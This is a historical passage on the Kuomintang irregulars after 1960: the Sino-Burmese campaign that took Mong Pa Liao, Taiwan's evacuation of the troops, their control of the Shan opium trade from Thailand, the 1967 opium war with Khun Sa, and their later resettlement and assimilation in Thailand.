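Taipei seems to have taken a similar view of what the army could buy for itself. In February 1961 the CIA's representative there reported that Chiang's son, Chiang Ching-kuo, had proposed replacing military supply flights with commercial channels through Bangkok or Vientiane (CIA 1961). He expected the irregulars' communities to get essential goods that way once they had a safe place to live. Merchants could supply rice and cloth, but they could not easily replace what else came through the airfield, such as trained paratroopers.

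### A border treaty removes the sanctuary

The irregulars had a sanctuary where they could rest and trade, partly because Burma feared China. The Burmese army had tried to enter it but could not hold the ground. The Chinese army was strong enough, but Burma did not want to invite it in because the two countries had never agreed on where their border ran.

*The Dragon on the White Elephant* (Chao 2026) explains why this fear was reasonable. Both Chinese governments published maps that claimed disputed parts of northern Burma. Chinese troops had also crossed a line drawn in 1941, but never marked on the ground, to attack Li Mi's men, and had then stayed. Chao takes this partly from a Taiwanese intelligence report, which is not a neutral source, but Chinese and Burmese troops did clash west of the line in 1955. Beijing later agreed to withdraw and demanded that Burmese soldiers stay out of the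 vacated area.

On 28 January 1960 Ne Win, then prime minister, and Zhou Enlai signed a border agreement, and a full treaty followed on 1 October. The governments also agreed in a memorandum that China would help clear out the irregulars, who might otherwise have disrupted the survey teams. In early November officers from both sides agreed that Chinese troops could enter a strip 300 kilometres long and 20 kilometres deep, but needed Burmese permission to pursue anyone beyond it.

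U Nu had returned as prime minister by then and approved the operation. Ne Win, who still commanded the army, was reportedly very unhappy about the decision.

### The size of the Chinese force

Several writers, including McCoy in *The Politics of Heroin in Southeast Asia* and Asia Pacific Media Services, put the Chinese force at 20,000. McCoy adds 5,000 Burmese soldiers, and Asia Pacific Media Services describes "human waves" of Chinese infantry in an operation called "Mekong River". In his memoirs, Liu Yuan-lin estimated the force at three divisions. But Ngeow found that Liu had taken this figure from a Chinese book that mentioned three divisions at a briefing and never claimed that all three went to Burma.

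Ngeow's sources list five regiments and one extra battalion. China assembled about 6,600 men for the first attack, and some of them never crossed the border. That figure is more credible than the higher estimates, which may reflect how the attack felt to the men who fled from it. Chinese military writers may have wanted to show their army winning with few troops, but they also admitted embarrassing failures in the field and identified the units involved.

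### Two attacks and the fall of Mong Pa Liao

The first attack began before dawn on 22 November 1960. The Chinese advanced along 22 routes, hoping to get behind the irregulars before they could escape. But the Chinese commanders had little experience of jungle warfare and few usable maps, and preparation for river crossings had consisted mostly of swimming lessons. Three of the six flanking forces arrived late, and the Chinese destroyed the garrisons at only six of sixteen targets. By 20 December they had put 467 irregulars out of action, a little over half the number they had planned. Two of Liu Yuan-lin's division commanders were among the dead.

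Liu avoided the Chinese after that and tried to take territory from the Burmese instead. The Burmese could not stop him, and on 18 January their liaison officers asked the Chinese for help. The two sides extended the Chinese zone by another fifty kilometres, which brought Mong Pa Liao within reach.

Three Chinese columns attacked on 25 January. The usual figure for this second force is 5,800 men, although the strengths recorded for the columns add up to about 7,400. The columns faced some 3,100 irregulars. Liu ordered a general retreat that night, and the base fell the next day. Most of his men crossed the Mekong into Laos with their wounded and much of their equipment. The Chinese, who averaged 300 metres an hour through the jungle, caught only 274 more irregulars before withdrawing on 9 February. Over both attacks, the irregulars suffered 741 casualties and the Chinese 258.

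Cao, Pan and Pan, the Taiwanese writers on guerrilla warfare, consider the campaign a failure because the main force escaped and soon looked for ways back into Burma. But they also argue that guerrillas cannot win without a base, and the Kuomintang troops had just lost one of about 30,000 square kilometres with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Opium money could not protect them once Burma and China had settled their border, and Taiwan was too far away to rescue them. According to Qin, whom Ngeow cites, the troops fought hard against the Burmese but quickly lost heart against the Chinese.

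Burma and China kept the Chinese role quiet. When the Burmese invited foreign military attachés to inspect the battlefield, the visitors picked up cartridge cases from weapons that neither the Burmese nor the irregulars used. State Department officials credited the capture of Mong Pa Liao to the Burmese army, but wrote in the same telegram that Chinese Communist troops had entered Burma. Forty years after the battle, the historian Victor Kaufman was still not certain that Chinese troops had joined the assault.

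### The ammunition and the aircraft

The Burmese found five tons of American ammunition at Mong Pa Liao. Taipei maintained that it had not sent Burma any of the military aid it had received since moving to Taiwan. Liu and Tsou have no wish to embarrass their own army, but they write that the captured weapons gave Washington proof that Taiwan had misused American aid.

In mid-February a Burmese fighter shot down a four-engined aircraft on its way to supply irregulars still in Burma. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Consolidated PB4Y-2 Privateer near Doi Tung*, two of the six crew parachuted to safety and four died. Return fire brought down the fighter and killed its pilot. The Privateer crashed on the Thai side of the border. Demonstrators gathered outside the American embassy in Rangoon.

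McCoy dates the incident to 16 February, but the State Department and the accident archive both give the 15th. The later date may be the day the news reached Taipei. According to the CIA report, a message from the irregulars reporting the loss arrived on the night of the 16th, while Chiang Ching-kuo and several generals were dining at the home of the CIA representative in Taipei.

The aircraft from Taiwan that came down in the Thai hills in mid-February made it much harder for Chiang Kai-shek to deny responsibility. On 14 January he had spoken to Ambassador Drumright of "our guerillas". But on 7 February, when Drumright asked him to bring Taiwan's own soldiers home, he replied sharply that the irregulars were not part of his armed forces and did not take orders from Taiwan.

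The CIA representative said Washington could retaliate by cancelling the delivery of a C-130 transport aircraft, dropping a joint plan called "wild dragon" or, most severely, suspending its entire military aid programme. He advised against all three because he believed the hints he had already given would work better. He also passed on Taipei's offer to withdraw its organised forces from Burma and take home those who were willing, if the Americans tacitly allowed 3,000 to 5,000 irregulars already in Laos to stay there with their weapons.

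Drumright made a stronger demand on 24 February. Chiang Ching-kuo and other senior officials worked on a reply until two in the morning, and the next afternoon Chiang Kai-shek agreed to evacuate "those elements responsive to our influence". According to the State Department, he told Drumright that the supply drops had already stopped, but warned that some irregulars would refuse to disarm whatever he said. His foreign minister could not remember him ever having admitted that the irregulars were of no use to the Nationalist cause.

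Chiang gave way much faster than in 1953, when Washington needed more than seven months to get a promise to withdraw 2,000 men. This time the irregulars had lost their base, and the evidence against Taipei was public. Washington also feared that the irregulars would give Beijing an excuse to intervene in the civil war in Laos. American officials warned that the discovery of Taiwan's flights could be disastrous for its seat at the United Nations.

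### The second evacuation

According to Taiwan's records, Operation Guolei ("national thunder") airlifted 4,406 people between 17 March and 30 April 1961. McCoy gives slightly earlier dates and about 4,200 "regulars", but the official total includes families, so the number of soldiers was probably lower. He writes that they were flown from Nam Tha in northern Laos to the Mekong, crossed by ferry, and went by truck to Chiang Rai in Thailand, where they boarded flights to Taiwan. Liu Yuan-lin's command ended in May, and Taipei abolished the Volunteer Army's name at the end of the month.

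About 5,000 men stayed, mostly in the Third and Fifth Armies, which had come through the fighting relatively intact. Most of Ly Wen-huan's soldiers came from Zhenkang, a county in Yunnan just across the border from Burma, and neither he nor they wanted to live on a distant island. Tuan Shi-wen at first agreed to go to Taiwan. Liu and Tsou, citing Qin, write that an officer of Taiwan's intelligence bureau then came to his headquarters and secretly passed on an order to stay. A former head of the bureau later denied that it had any connection with either army.

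The story of the secret order is believable because Taipei had told the CIA in February that it wanted several thousand armed men to remain in Laos, and it had secretly rebuilt the army after the first evacuation. If the story is true, Tuan's men were obeying Taipei when they appeared to defy it, and their refusal to leave is poor evidence that Taiwan had lost control. The Third Army is a better example of independence, since its men had their own reasons to stay and could support themselves through trade.

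In August 1961 U Nu told Chester Bowles, an American under secretary of state, that Taiwan had apparently cut all ties with the remaining irregulars and that they had dispersed. Bowles was less confident, as he reported in *Telegram From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)*. He had seen an unconfirmed report from Taipei of 3,000 organised irregulars in Burma, and wanted American officials to watch for any new contact. At least one unit had stayed in northern Burma, and Taipei later resumed supplying it.

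### What the war did to Burma

U Nu told Bowles that the shipments to the irregulars in 1952 and 1953 had "very nearly broken" the back of his government. The historian Kenton Clymer, cited by Chao, estimates that Burma had deployed about 80 percent of its forces against the irregulars by 1953.

The historians Robert Taylor and Mary Callahan argue that the war's effects lasted well beyond the fighting. By their account, the war took up to 40 percent of the state budget and turned a loose collection of units into a professional army. It also turned many Shans against Rangoon. In *The Tragic History of the KMT Troops in the Golden Triangle, 1950-1981*, a review of Qin's book, Chang regrets that Qin never discusses whether the irregulars militarised Burma. Qin's book is the most detailed history from the Taiwanese archives, but it therefore offers little help in testing the argument.

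The 40 percent figure is more plausible as the cost of the whole army than of the campaign against the irregulars alone. Burma was fighting several wars with the same soldiers, so the cost of any one war is hard to separate from the rest.

The claim about professionalisation is more convincing. Unlike Burma's other enemies, the irregulars could bring in new American weapons by air, and they had won most of their battles in 1950 even without them. A government that expected more such battles and also feared a Chinese invasion had good reason to train officers and build a central command. But the Karens and the Communists had nearly brought down the state before the irregulars mattered, and they would have pushed any government towards a larger army. The new army also had limits, since it still needed Chinese help in January 1961. The irregulars probably sped up the change and influenced the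 kind of army Burma built, but they were not the only cause.

The causes of the Shan revolt are more disputed. The war brought large numbers of Burmese soldiers into hills that Rangoon had hardly governed, and they lived off the villages much as the irregulars did. This gave ordinary Shans a reason to resent both armies. Li Mi also tried to use such resentment, proposing an alliance in 1952 with princes who feared for their hereditary powers. Little good evidence exists of how the Shans responded, and Chang considers Qin's treatment of the Shans' relations with the irregulars weak.

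Chao puts more weight on the constitution. Rangoon had promised the Shan State autonomy but steadily reduced the princes' authority. In 1958, when the state's right to vote on secession took effect, Shan radicals formed an armed group to defend the princely system. They first fought the government in 1959. This quarrel would have existed without the Chinese soldiers, but the irregulars made it worse by drawing in the Burmese army and giving Rangoon a strong reason to keep it there.

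The irregulars had a less direct influence on the Kachin revolt farther north. Chao's Kachin informants blamed the revolt on the 1960 treaty, which gave China several villages, including Hpimaw, Gawlum and Kangfang. The irregulars gave Burma one more reason to sign the treaty, though Burma wanted a settled border with China in any case. The Kachins also resented the government's interference with their traditional chiefs and its decision to dissolve a Kachin special force. They founded a political organisation in 1960 and an army the next year.

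Ne Win overthrew U Nu in 1962. His anger over the joint campaign may have contributed, but it was minor compared with his army's fear that the country would break up. Sao Shwe Thaike, a moderate Shan prince, had been asking for a looser federation, and after the coup the army arrested him and other moderates. In 1964 other princes formed the Shan State Army to fight for self-determination.

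## Living from the trade in Thailand, 1961 to the 1980s

### What Taiwan still paid for

When the Third and Fifth Armies refused to leave in 1961, Taipei removed them from its list of units and stopped supplying them. Cui (2022), in *KMT Troops and the Border Consolidation Process in Northern Thailand*, attributes the refusal partly to officers who expected to lose their standing on Taiwan. Most of the officers came from irregular units, which Taipei did not trust.

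McCoy writes in *The Politics of Heroin in Southeast Asia* that the CIA soon hired 2,000 to 3,000 of the Kuomintang soldiers who had stayed in Laos to strengthen the right-wing side in the civil war there. They served at Nam Tha until the garrison began to collapse in mid-1962, then crossed the Mekong into Thailand. Cui dates the first arrivals in Thailand to the spring of 1961, so the soldiers probably came in stages.

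Taipei went on paying a much smaller group, the First Independent Unit, whose roughly 400 intelligence operatives spied on China from posts along the Burmese border and sent sabotage parties across it. Their commander, General Ma Ching-kuo, answered to Chiang Ching-kuo in Taipei, and according to McCoy, Ma's funding never stopped.

American officials described the break with Taiwan as complete. The CIA's *Opium Production and Movement in Southeast Asia* (1971) stated that the irregulars' ties with the Nationalist government had been "severed for years". McAvoy agreed in *The Diplomatic War on Heroin* (1975), a case study for a State Department seminar. Both were probably referring to the two large armies. One press report of the period described military supplies from Taiwan at Chiang Mai and Taiwanese officials accompanying raids, which could well have been support for Ma.

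The Fifth Army benefited indirectly from Ma's subsidy. Tuan Shi-wen lent Ma troops, at least once for a full-scale raid into Yunnan, and in return Tuan's men could use Ma's listening posts as opium-trading centres. Taiwan was therefore still paying for a few of the outposts where the Fifth Army, which it had disowned, bought opium.

Ma's unit also dealt in opium, but McCoy describes the trade as secondary to its spying. The two armies without a subsidy put the trade first. The subsidy may explain the difference, but Ma's intelligence officers may also have cared more about their mission to begin with.

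Taipei lost its authority over the irregulars when its payments ended. In 1953 it had been able to bring home roughly half of the army. In the 1960s it wanted to reunite the irregulars under Ma, but Tuan and Ly Wen-huan saw no reason to give up their profitable independence. Ma could not even settle the quarrel between them.

### Refugees with machine guns

The irregulars had kept a single command in Burma, but in Thailand they split, and each general fortified his own mountain near the border. Tuan chose Mae Salong, about 50 kilometres north-west of the town of Chiang Rai, and Ly chose Tham Ngop, about 80 kilometres west of the town. The two generals apparently agreed to divide the Shan States along the Salween to keep their men from fighting each other.

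| Unit | Commander | Men, by McCoy's count | Men, by the CIA's 1971 estimate | Where it traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Army | Tuan Shi-wen | 1,800 | 1,400 to 1,900 | East of the Salween |
| Third Army | Ly Wen-huan | 1,400 | 1,200 to 1,700 | West of the Salween |
| First Independent Unit | Ma Ching-kuo | 400 | No separate figure | Posts near the Chinese border |

The Thai government called these men "civilian refugees" and claimed to have broken up their units. The irregulars helped by staying in their camps and wearing civilian clothes when they went to town. The pretence worked well enough that a United Nations team studied Thailand's drug problem for two months in early 1967 without finding substantial evidence of them.

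Thailand wanted the Kuomintang troops because it had never properly governed its northern border and feared both Burma and the Communists. Cui finds that Thailand objected as early as March 1954 to Taipei's plan to withdraw all the irregulars, and that in 1961 it asked Taipei's ambassador to put troops back in the north. Tuan told *The New York Times* in 1966 that if his men were not there, the Communists would be. A Thai observer estimated that without the Kuomintang troops, the Thai army would have needed at least two divisions to hold the border.

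Calling the men refugees let Thailand use them as a border force without answering for their part in the opium trade. Admitting the arrangement would have been awkward, because foreign governments had twice pressed for the troops' removal from the region and Thai officials had been sensitive about opium since Phao's scandals in the 1950s. Officials also had money at stake. *Part Two... New Opium War* (1971), a newspaper article, reported that the irregulars paid off the border police and, through them, the interior minister.

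The generals no longer took orders from Taipei, but they needed Thailand's permission to stay there. They were safer than they had been in Burma, because the Burmese and Chinese armies could not enter Thailand without attacking an ally of the United States.

### From the poppy field to the border

Somboon, a resident of Mae Salong, told a reporter for The World's *They were CIA-backed Chinese rebels* (2019) that the caravans' first horse would come over the border at about ten in the morning and that horses would keep coming until after dark.

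The armies began arranging their opium purchases months earlier through a network of radio posts. McCoy counts eleven posts on Tuan's side of the Salween and seven on Ly's, which stretched some 400 kilometres from Tham Ngop to Lashio. Each post had 80 to 100 soldiers, who both guarded it and bought opium. At planting time they toured the surrounding area, paid advances to village headmen, bought options from local traders and bargained with Shan rebels. Before the caravans left Thailand in October or November, every post radioed in the size and value of the harvest it expected, so that the generals could plan a route and decide how many mules to send.

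The irregulars' caravans were much larger than anyone else's. Shan rebel caravans seldom had more than 50 animals, while the irregulars' had between 100 and 600. A typical one of 400 mules could bring back about 20 tons of opium with an escort of some 300 men. The escort carried mortars, heavy machine guns and recoilless rifles. It also had field radios to call the nearest post for help, so it needed fewer guards for each mule. Most caravans went north between October and March and came back between March and August.

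The radio posts did not guarantee access to the opium fields. Tuan's caravans travelled about 270 kilometres north to Ving Ngun in the Wa hills until the Burmese Communists began operating there in 1969. After that, he had to rely on travelling merchants to bring the opium out.

The irregulars also took over much of the trade inside Thailand, helped by the country's 1959 ban on growing and smoking opium. Farmers went on growing it, but small Thai traders were afraid of the police. An Australian anthropologist studied Ban Wat, a trading village near Chiang Mai, where the number of major dealers fell from twenty at the height of the boom to one by 1968. Police seizures had ruined two of the dealers, and a third went broke when his customers moved to another province without paying their debts.

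An army could keep the demands of the police low and find families who had moved away. Yunnanese shopkeepers associated with the irregulars opened permanent stores in the hill villages and, as in the Shan States, sold goods on credit against the coming opium crop. McCoy calls the result debt slavery, while a 1962 report by the Thai interior ministry described shopkeepers competing to give credit. The two accounts may describe different villages. Near the end of the season, armed caravans collected the opium the merchants had bought. American missionaries told McCoy that women and children fled into the forest when a caravan approached.

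### Tolls and escorts

The irregulars also made money from other traders' opium. Smaller caravans could join one of theirs for a protection fee of $9 a kilogram. The irregulars also charged a transit tax of $4.50 on every kilogram entering Thailand, where opium was banned. CIA analysts wrote that competitors had to pay either a heavy tax at checkpoints or a fee for an escort.

The protection fee was high, but a small trader could have good reason to pay it. One Shan rebel leader thought that a caravan needed at least fifty armed men to survive the journey and two hundred to be really safe. In mid-1971 an M-16 rifle cost $250 to $300 in Chiang Mai, so arming two hundred guards would have cost at least $50,000 before wages. A merchant with fifty mules carried about 2.5 tons and would have owed the irregulars $22,500.

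The tax could have supported a large part of the force even if the armies owned little of the trade themselves. At Taipei's 1950 rate of pay, the two armies' 3,200 soldiers would have cost about $170,000 a year, which the armies could have raised by taxing 38 tons of other people's opium. However, wages had surely risen since 1950, and nobody has published the generals' accounts.

Collecting the tax depended on the border posts. The CIA reported in 1966 and 1967 that the irregulars patrolled about 120 kilometres of the frontier. By mid-1971 Shan rebel leaders said that the irregulars' revenue collectors covered the whole border from Mae Sai to Mae Hong Son. The rebels paid the tax, so they were well placed to know, but they may also have exaggerated.

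### Did they control 90 percent of the trade?

McCoy states both that the irregulars controlled about 90 percent of Burma's opium trade and that their caravans carried about 90 percent of its opium exports. These claims differ because an armed group can control opium that belongs to someone else, and much of Burma's crop never left the region.

In January 1971, the CIA estimated that the irregulars handled more than 80 percent of the opium grown in the Shan State, which is close to McCoy's figure. He cites other CIA reports in the same chapter, so the two figures may rest on some of the same informants.

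McCoy's own numbers make it hard to accept that the two armies hauled 90 percent of Burma's opium exports. The CIA put the country's crop at about 400 tons a year. If half of that was exported, the armies' share would have been 180 tons, enough to fill nine caravans of 400 mules, with about 2,700 guards in total. But the eighteen radio posts needed at least 1,440 men, which left fewer than 1,800 of the armies' 3,200 soldiers to guard about six caravans at a time. The generals could have hired more guards or sent some caravans twice, so this isn't a firm limit, but no one would have been left to patrol the border.

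Later American reports suggest a smaller share. *The U.S. Heroin Problem and Southeast Asia* (1972), a report by a staff survey team of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, put only 300 to 400 irregulars inside Burma and described the opium convoys from the Shan States as belonging to militia leaders. The Burmese government let these militias, the Khakweyei, trade in return for fighting rebels. McAvoy reports that they delivered 160 tons to the Thai border in the 1972 harvest months alone, which was 40 percent of the crop if it was still around 400 tons.

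The irregulars probably collected something on most of the opium that left the Shan States in the late 1960s, but they owned much less than 90 percent of it. By 1972 the militias had become serious competitors.

### An army that needed guns

Tuan defended the opium business to a British journalist in 1967. He said that he had to go on fighting Communism, that "an army must have guns, and to buy guns you must have money", and that opium was the only money in the hills.

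He was right that opium could now buy weapons. In the early 1950s the irregulars had struggled to replace theirs, but the wars in Laos and Vietnam had since filled the region with American arms. According to the CIA, hill insurgents bought most of their weapons from Lao soldiers, and the irregulars sometimes acted as middlemen. At the 1967 wholesale price, an M-16 cost about as much as eight to ten kilograms of opium.

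Tuan's account of the motive is less convincing. According to a British report written after the 1967 war, it was hard to tell whether groups like his traded in opium to buy guns or would "buy guns in order to trade in opium". Tuan spent most of his time in Chiang Mai enjoying a large fortune, and McCoy thinks he launched his occasional raids into China to polish his image. The CIA concluded that opium had long been the irregulars' overriding interest. Tuan may still have been sincere. He needed the guns to protect the caravans whatever he thought about Communism, and his army had little time to invade Yunnan because it had to earn its living every year.

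### The opium war of 1967

The first serious challenge came from Khun Sa, who then went by the name Chan Shee-fu and led one of the Burmese government's militias. In February 1967 he demanded that the irregulars' caravans in the Wa hills pay him the same transit tax that he paid the irregulars at the Thai and Lao borders. The irregulars' radio posts also reported that his agents had bought unprecedented quantities of opium.

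By June Khun Sa had assembled 300 mules and 16 tons of opium, worth $500,000 wholesale in Chiang Mai. The buyer was Ouane Rattikone, the commander-in-chief of the Lao army, who wanted it delivered to his refinery at Ban Khwan, a lumber village on the Lao bank of the Mekong. McCoy calculates that Khun Sa's share of the profit would buy at least a thousand carbines and let him expand his force from 2,000 men to 3,000, almost as many as Tuan and Ly had together. If he got through, he could also show other traders that they did not have to pay.

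Tuan and Ly now let Ma mediate. Taipei had urged them to cooperate without success, but because their income was threatened, they merged their best units into an expedition of a thousand men.

Khun Sa's convoy left Ving Ngun in the monsoon rains for a march of about 320 kilometres. Smaller caravans joined it on the way, and by the time it reached Kengtung it had 500 men and 300 mules in a single file more than a mile long. Lookouts followed it from the hills and radioed its position to Mae Salong. The irregulars ambushed it east of Kengtung, but the rearguard counter-attacked and the mules escaped. The convoy crossed the Mekong on 14 and 15 July and reached Ban Khwan two days later.

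Khun Sa's men warned the villagers that there would probably be a battle. The head of the primary school hurried downriver to tell the nearest Lao army company, whose commander advised him to evacuate. Over the next ten days the village's twenty families moved their belongings across the river to Thailand. The Shan troops dug in at a sawmill that also belonged to Ouane and built a barricade out of his logs. The sawmill stood on a sandbank jutting into the Mekong, with a lumberyard deep in mud on the landward side.

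The irregulars arrived on 26 July. The same day a Lao officer flew in by helicopter with an order from Ouane for everyone to leave the country. The irregulars demanded $250,000, half the value of the opium, to leave. Khun Sa, who was still in Burma, radioed his men to stay where they were. Several hundred reinforcements came from Mae Salong, and on 29 July the irregulars attacked the barricade. Both sides fought with mortars, heavy machine guns and recoilless rifles.

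At noon the next day six Lao aircraft flew up the river and bombed both sides. The raids continued for two days, four or five a day. Ouane had obtained the prime minister's consent and taken command himself. He placed a battalion of paratroopers south of the village and sent two infantry battalions down the trail from the north.

The 400 surviving Shans escaped across the river in boats, leaving behind 82 dead and most of the opium. The irregulars had no boats and did not want to abandon their heavy weapons. They retreated north along the bank for about ten kilometres before the Lao infantry surrounded them. After two weeks of talks, they paid Ouane $7,500 for permission to go home. About 700 crossed into Thailand on 19 August. They had lost 70 men killed and 24 machine guns. Thai police made a token attempt to disarm them. The men then rode back to Mae Salong in eighteen chartered buses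 with their remaining weapons, including 70 machine guns.

Ouane lost a refinery and his sawmill suffered some damage, but he got most of the opium without paying for it. He reportedly gave each paratrooper enough money to build a simple house. He also won the right, previously held by the irregulars, to tax Burmese opium entering Laos.

The irregulars had used their revenue to build a good infantry force, but they could not defend against six propeller-driven fighters, and no government would send aircraft to rescue them. Still, they had stopped Khun Sa. Shan caravans went on paying them at the Thai border, and by early 1971 Khun Sa was in a Burmese prison. In 1972, McCoy prematurely called Khun Sa's challenge the first and last.

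### What the toll was worth

*Part Two... New Opium War* describes a smaller war. In this account, Khun Sa had 200 packhorses and nine tons of opium, and did not intend to pay the usual $80,000 protection fee. Nearly thirty men died, and the Lao government captured only half a ton of the opium.

The two accounts together give a rough idea of the toll. McCoy's figure of $500,000 for 16 tons values the opium at about $31 a kilogram. A fee of $80,000 on nine tons is about $9 a kilogram, or 28 percent of that value. This rate almost exactly matches the protection fee that McCoy reports separately.

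This calculation is rough because it takes the price from one account and the fee from another, and they disagree about the size of the cargo. If the $80,000 was the fee for the whole convoy and McCoy is right that the opium was worth $500,000, the toll was only 16 percent. The price is also for Chiang Mai, while this opium was going to Laos. Both accounts imply that each animal carried about 50 kilograms, a normal load, so comparing the loads doesn't show which account is better. McCoy's version is much more detailed and draws on Thai police reports for the losses, so it is probably more accurate about the battle.

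Even at 16 percent, the toll was worth fighting over, because the irregulars collected it without planting, buying or refining anything. But they could charge it only as long as nobody passed without paying, so letting one large convoy through unpaid could cost them far more than $80,000.

### Thailand puts them to work

After the battle, the irregulars could no longer pass as refugees. The Thai government announced that they were invading and sent several thousand soldiers to Chiang Mai. It then placed the irregulars' camps under army supervision and required their generals to account to Bangkok for every movement in and out. McCoy finds no further effort to weaken them. Thailand soon gave them official status as paramilitary forces to help fight a rebellion.

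The trouble had begun in May 1967 in a village of the Hmong, a hill people whom Thais then called Meo. Officials came to collect bribes for letting the villagers clear opium fields. The villagers paid the first two groups but attacked the third, who were provincial police. The next day sixty policemen burned the village down. Army operations that autumn provoked a wider uprising, and in 1968 the air force bombed the hills. By 1970 guerrillas allied with the Communist Party of Thailand were attacking lowland villages and ambushing cars.

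The Thai army was poor at mountain warfare, but the irregulars had fought in the mountains for twenty years and spoke the hill languages or Yunnanese, which many hill people understood. Tuan recruited Akha, Lisu and Lahu men from the west of Chiang Rai province to fight the Hmong in the east.

According to Cui, the Thai defence minister approached Tuan and Ly at the end of 1969, after guerrillas had assassinated the governor of Chiang Rai, and offered supplies in return for their help. McCoy writes that 1,400 irregulars went into action in December 1969, but the irregulars' own campaign report, which Cui found in a private collection, begins on 10 December 1970. The later date fits better with American records that place the negotiations over the irregulars' future in the second half of 1970, though some men may have gone into action earlier.

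The irregulars fought six large campaigns between then and the end of 1975. By mid-1971 a senior officer claimed they had killed more than 150 guerrillas, but many others withdrew into Laos and came back. From 1971 the irregulars also built and guarded roads through the border hills, and the guerrillas kept attacking the roads until 1979. One former soldier remembered joining a "death squad" and facing bands of about ten men who laid mines and cut off the water.

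The irregulars now had a patron again. A British official's letter in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Review of narcotics problem in Hong Kong* (1973) mentions Thai government money and CIA "advisers" who fought beside them. The official had heard the advisers complain that it was hard to get artillery support through the Thai army's radio network. He added that the irregulars had cleared the guerrillas very efficiently from an area that Thailand had promised them to live in, but had done little aggressive patrolling since. They worked hard for land of their own, which they could not buy with opium money without Thai consent.

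### Twenty-six tons of opium

General Kriangsak Chamanan of the Thai supreme command negotiated the terms. Once the irregulars had cleared out the guerrillas, they were to hand in their weapons, accept Thai authority and leave the opium business. Thailand would give them tea seedlings, livestock and farm equipment. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1971), Tuan and Ly asked to put off the opium ban until they had sold the 1971 crop, because they needed the income while they settled. Kriangsak evidently felt obliged to let that year's caravans through.

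American diplomats wanted to go further and use the irregulars to attack other groups' opium caravans. Kriangsak agreed to think about it, but said a few Thais would have to go along to make sure the irregulars did not double-cross them.

The CIA did not believe the generals would stop trading opium. Nelson (1971) pointed out in *Memorandum From the Chief of the Far East Division* that opium had been the irregulars' main revenue for many years and that they could find a reason to postpone the ban again in 1972.

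In October the generals declared a stock of 14,000 *choi*, a local measure of about 1.6 kilograms, or some 22 tons. Kriangsak proposed that Thailand buy it in a one-time purchase. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Thailand* (1971) put the price at close to $1 million and noted that Kriangsak was short of money to feed and house the irregulars' families.

On 7 March 1972 Thai officials burned 26 tons of opium at a military base near Chiang Mai. The United States had contributed 20.8 million baht, almost $1 million, and Thailand another 17 million. The money was officially for resettlement, but the American share came to about $38 per kilogram of opium, slightly more than the market price in October, so the generals had in effect sold their stock. Staff of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs warned that buying opium in this way could encourage people to grow more.

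That July the columnist Jack Anderson wrote that the irregulars had packed the bags with fodder and that only about five tons were opium. The Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs (1972), which had succeeded Harry Anslinger's bureau, called a press conference the next day. It showed a film of the burning and said that its chemist had cut into each of the 319 bags at random, taken a smear and found opium every time.

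The bureau had paid for the opium and had every reason to defend the purchase, but its evidence is strong against Anderson's version. Each bag held twenty wrapped balls. If most of those balls had contained only fodder, 319 random cuts could not all have struck opium. A smear is weaker evidence of how pure each ball was. An informer told one official that the bags were 70 percent opium and 30 percent fodder, and the smears alone can't rule that out, although the chemist reported no more plant debris than usual. (A senior Thai official also said that the irregulars had brought 27 tons. There was no money for the last ton, and the authorities told them to take it out of Thailand. Nobody seems to know where it went.)

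A bigger problem was that the 26 tons, even if all of it was pure, equaled only about a fifteenth of Burma's annual crop, and the generals had already moved most of that year's purchases. In April 1972, a month after the fire, NBC News reported a heroin laboratory at Ly's headquarters. Many officers and men rejected the resettlement terms, and Tuan and Ly said they no longer controlled them. Taipei had made much the same excuse about the irregulars in 1953.

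Burma disbanded its militias in 1973, and McAvoy found that the irregulars in Thailand took over much of the militias' trade. He describes Ly's men as the largest traders and refiners of heroin in the Golden Triangle and says their motives were entirely mercenary. His study presents the American drug campaign in Asia as a success, so he had little reason to exaggerate this failure. Nelson's doubts were justified, at least about the Third Army.

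The deal gave Thailand more control over the irregulars. The British official thought Kriangsak had much more influence over them in 1973 than fifteen months earlier, although they were charging tolls on roads they had built and their spending of the opium money seemed to be getting out of hand.

### Tea, identity cards and old age

After 1971, Thailand settled the soldiers and their families in thirteen border villages. Wang Huifen, who grew up in Mae Salong, told Cui that the veterans cleared the main road through the forest by hand and that nobody went out after three or four in the afternoon because of the wild animals.

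The irregulars fought their last major battle for Thailand in 1981. About 400 of them joined a four-month offensive against Communist bases around Khao Kho, in Phetchabun province, far south of their villages. They captured the area, and the regional army commander sent them a letter of praise. Mo Xianghai, a veteran's son who had broken his leg fighting the guerrillas the year before, told Cui, "We are not Thai soldiers but Chinese who want to survive in Thailand." His pension was much lower than a Thai soldier's.

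The victory also removed Thailand's main reason for keeping them armed. In 1984 the Thai government adopted an assimilation policy that required the irregulars to surrender their weapons, dissolve their military organisation and close their Chinese schools. In return they could receive citizenship and free plots in the hills. The World of Chinese's *The Left-Behind Village* credits Tuan and other community leaders with negotiating the exchange of arms for citizenship. Kriangsak had offered similar terms more than ten years earlier, but Tuan died in 1981, before the policy was adopted. His tomb stands above Mae Salong.

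The change was slow, and by June 1987 only about 2,900 of an estimated 13,000 to 20,000 people in the villages held Thai citizenship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Remaining Veterans of China’s ‘Lost Army’ Cling to Old Life Styles*. Thailand had let two villages keep their weapons for defence against Khun Sa, by then a powerful opium warlord, and officials said people elsewhere were hiding weapons.

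American drug officials and Thai military sources told the newspaper that the irregulars might be less involved in narcotics than before but remained heavily invested in the heroin trade. Ly was 69 and nearly blind, but his group still controlled stretches of the border where smugglers moved drugs, jade, antiques and consumer goods. These were officials' estimates, not court findings, but they suggest that the business outlasted the army by several years. This is plausible because men with capital and contacts no longer needed an army to invest in drug shipments.

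Most families had to find other work. Oolong tea plants from Taiwan grew well in the cool air of Mae Salong, and tourists took the paved road up to the plantations. In the 1980s Taiwan also sent textbooks and teachers to the villages to educate the irregulars' children. It had stopped supplying the soldiers with ammunition two decades earlier.

The schools were the hardest part of assimilation. In the early 1970s pupils came from as far away as Songkhla, in southern Thailand, to learn Mandarin at the school in Tuan's camp, where nobody spoke Thai. Tuan paid the school fees of Zhang Taihua, whose father had died in battle. Zhang remembered police inspecting Chinese schools during the day. His school moved its Chinese lessons to the evening.

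Mae Salong still has Chinese street signs, and Chinese is almost as common there as Thai, but children now take Thai names. Only a few elderly people from Ly's time remain at Tham Ngop, and their memories are fading, according to Nepali Times' *Tham Ngop*.

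## Armies that inherited the trade and what they show, 1967 to 2026

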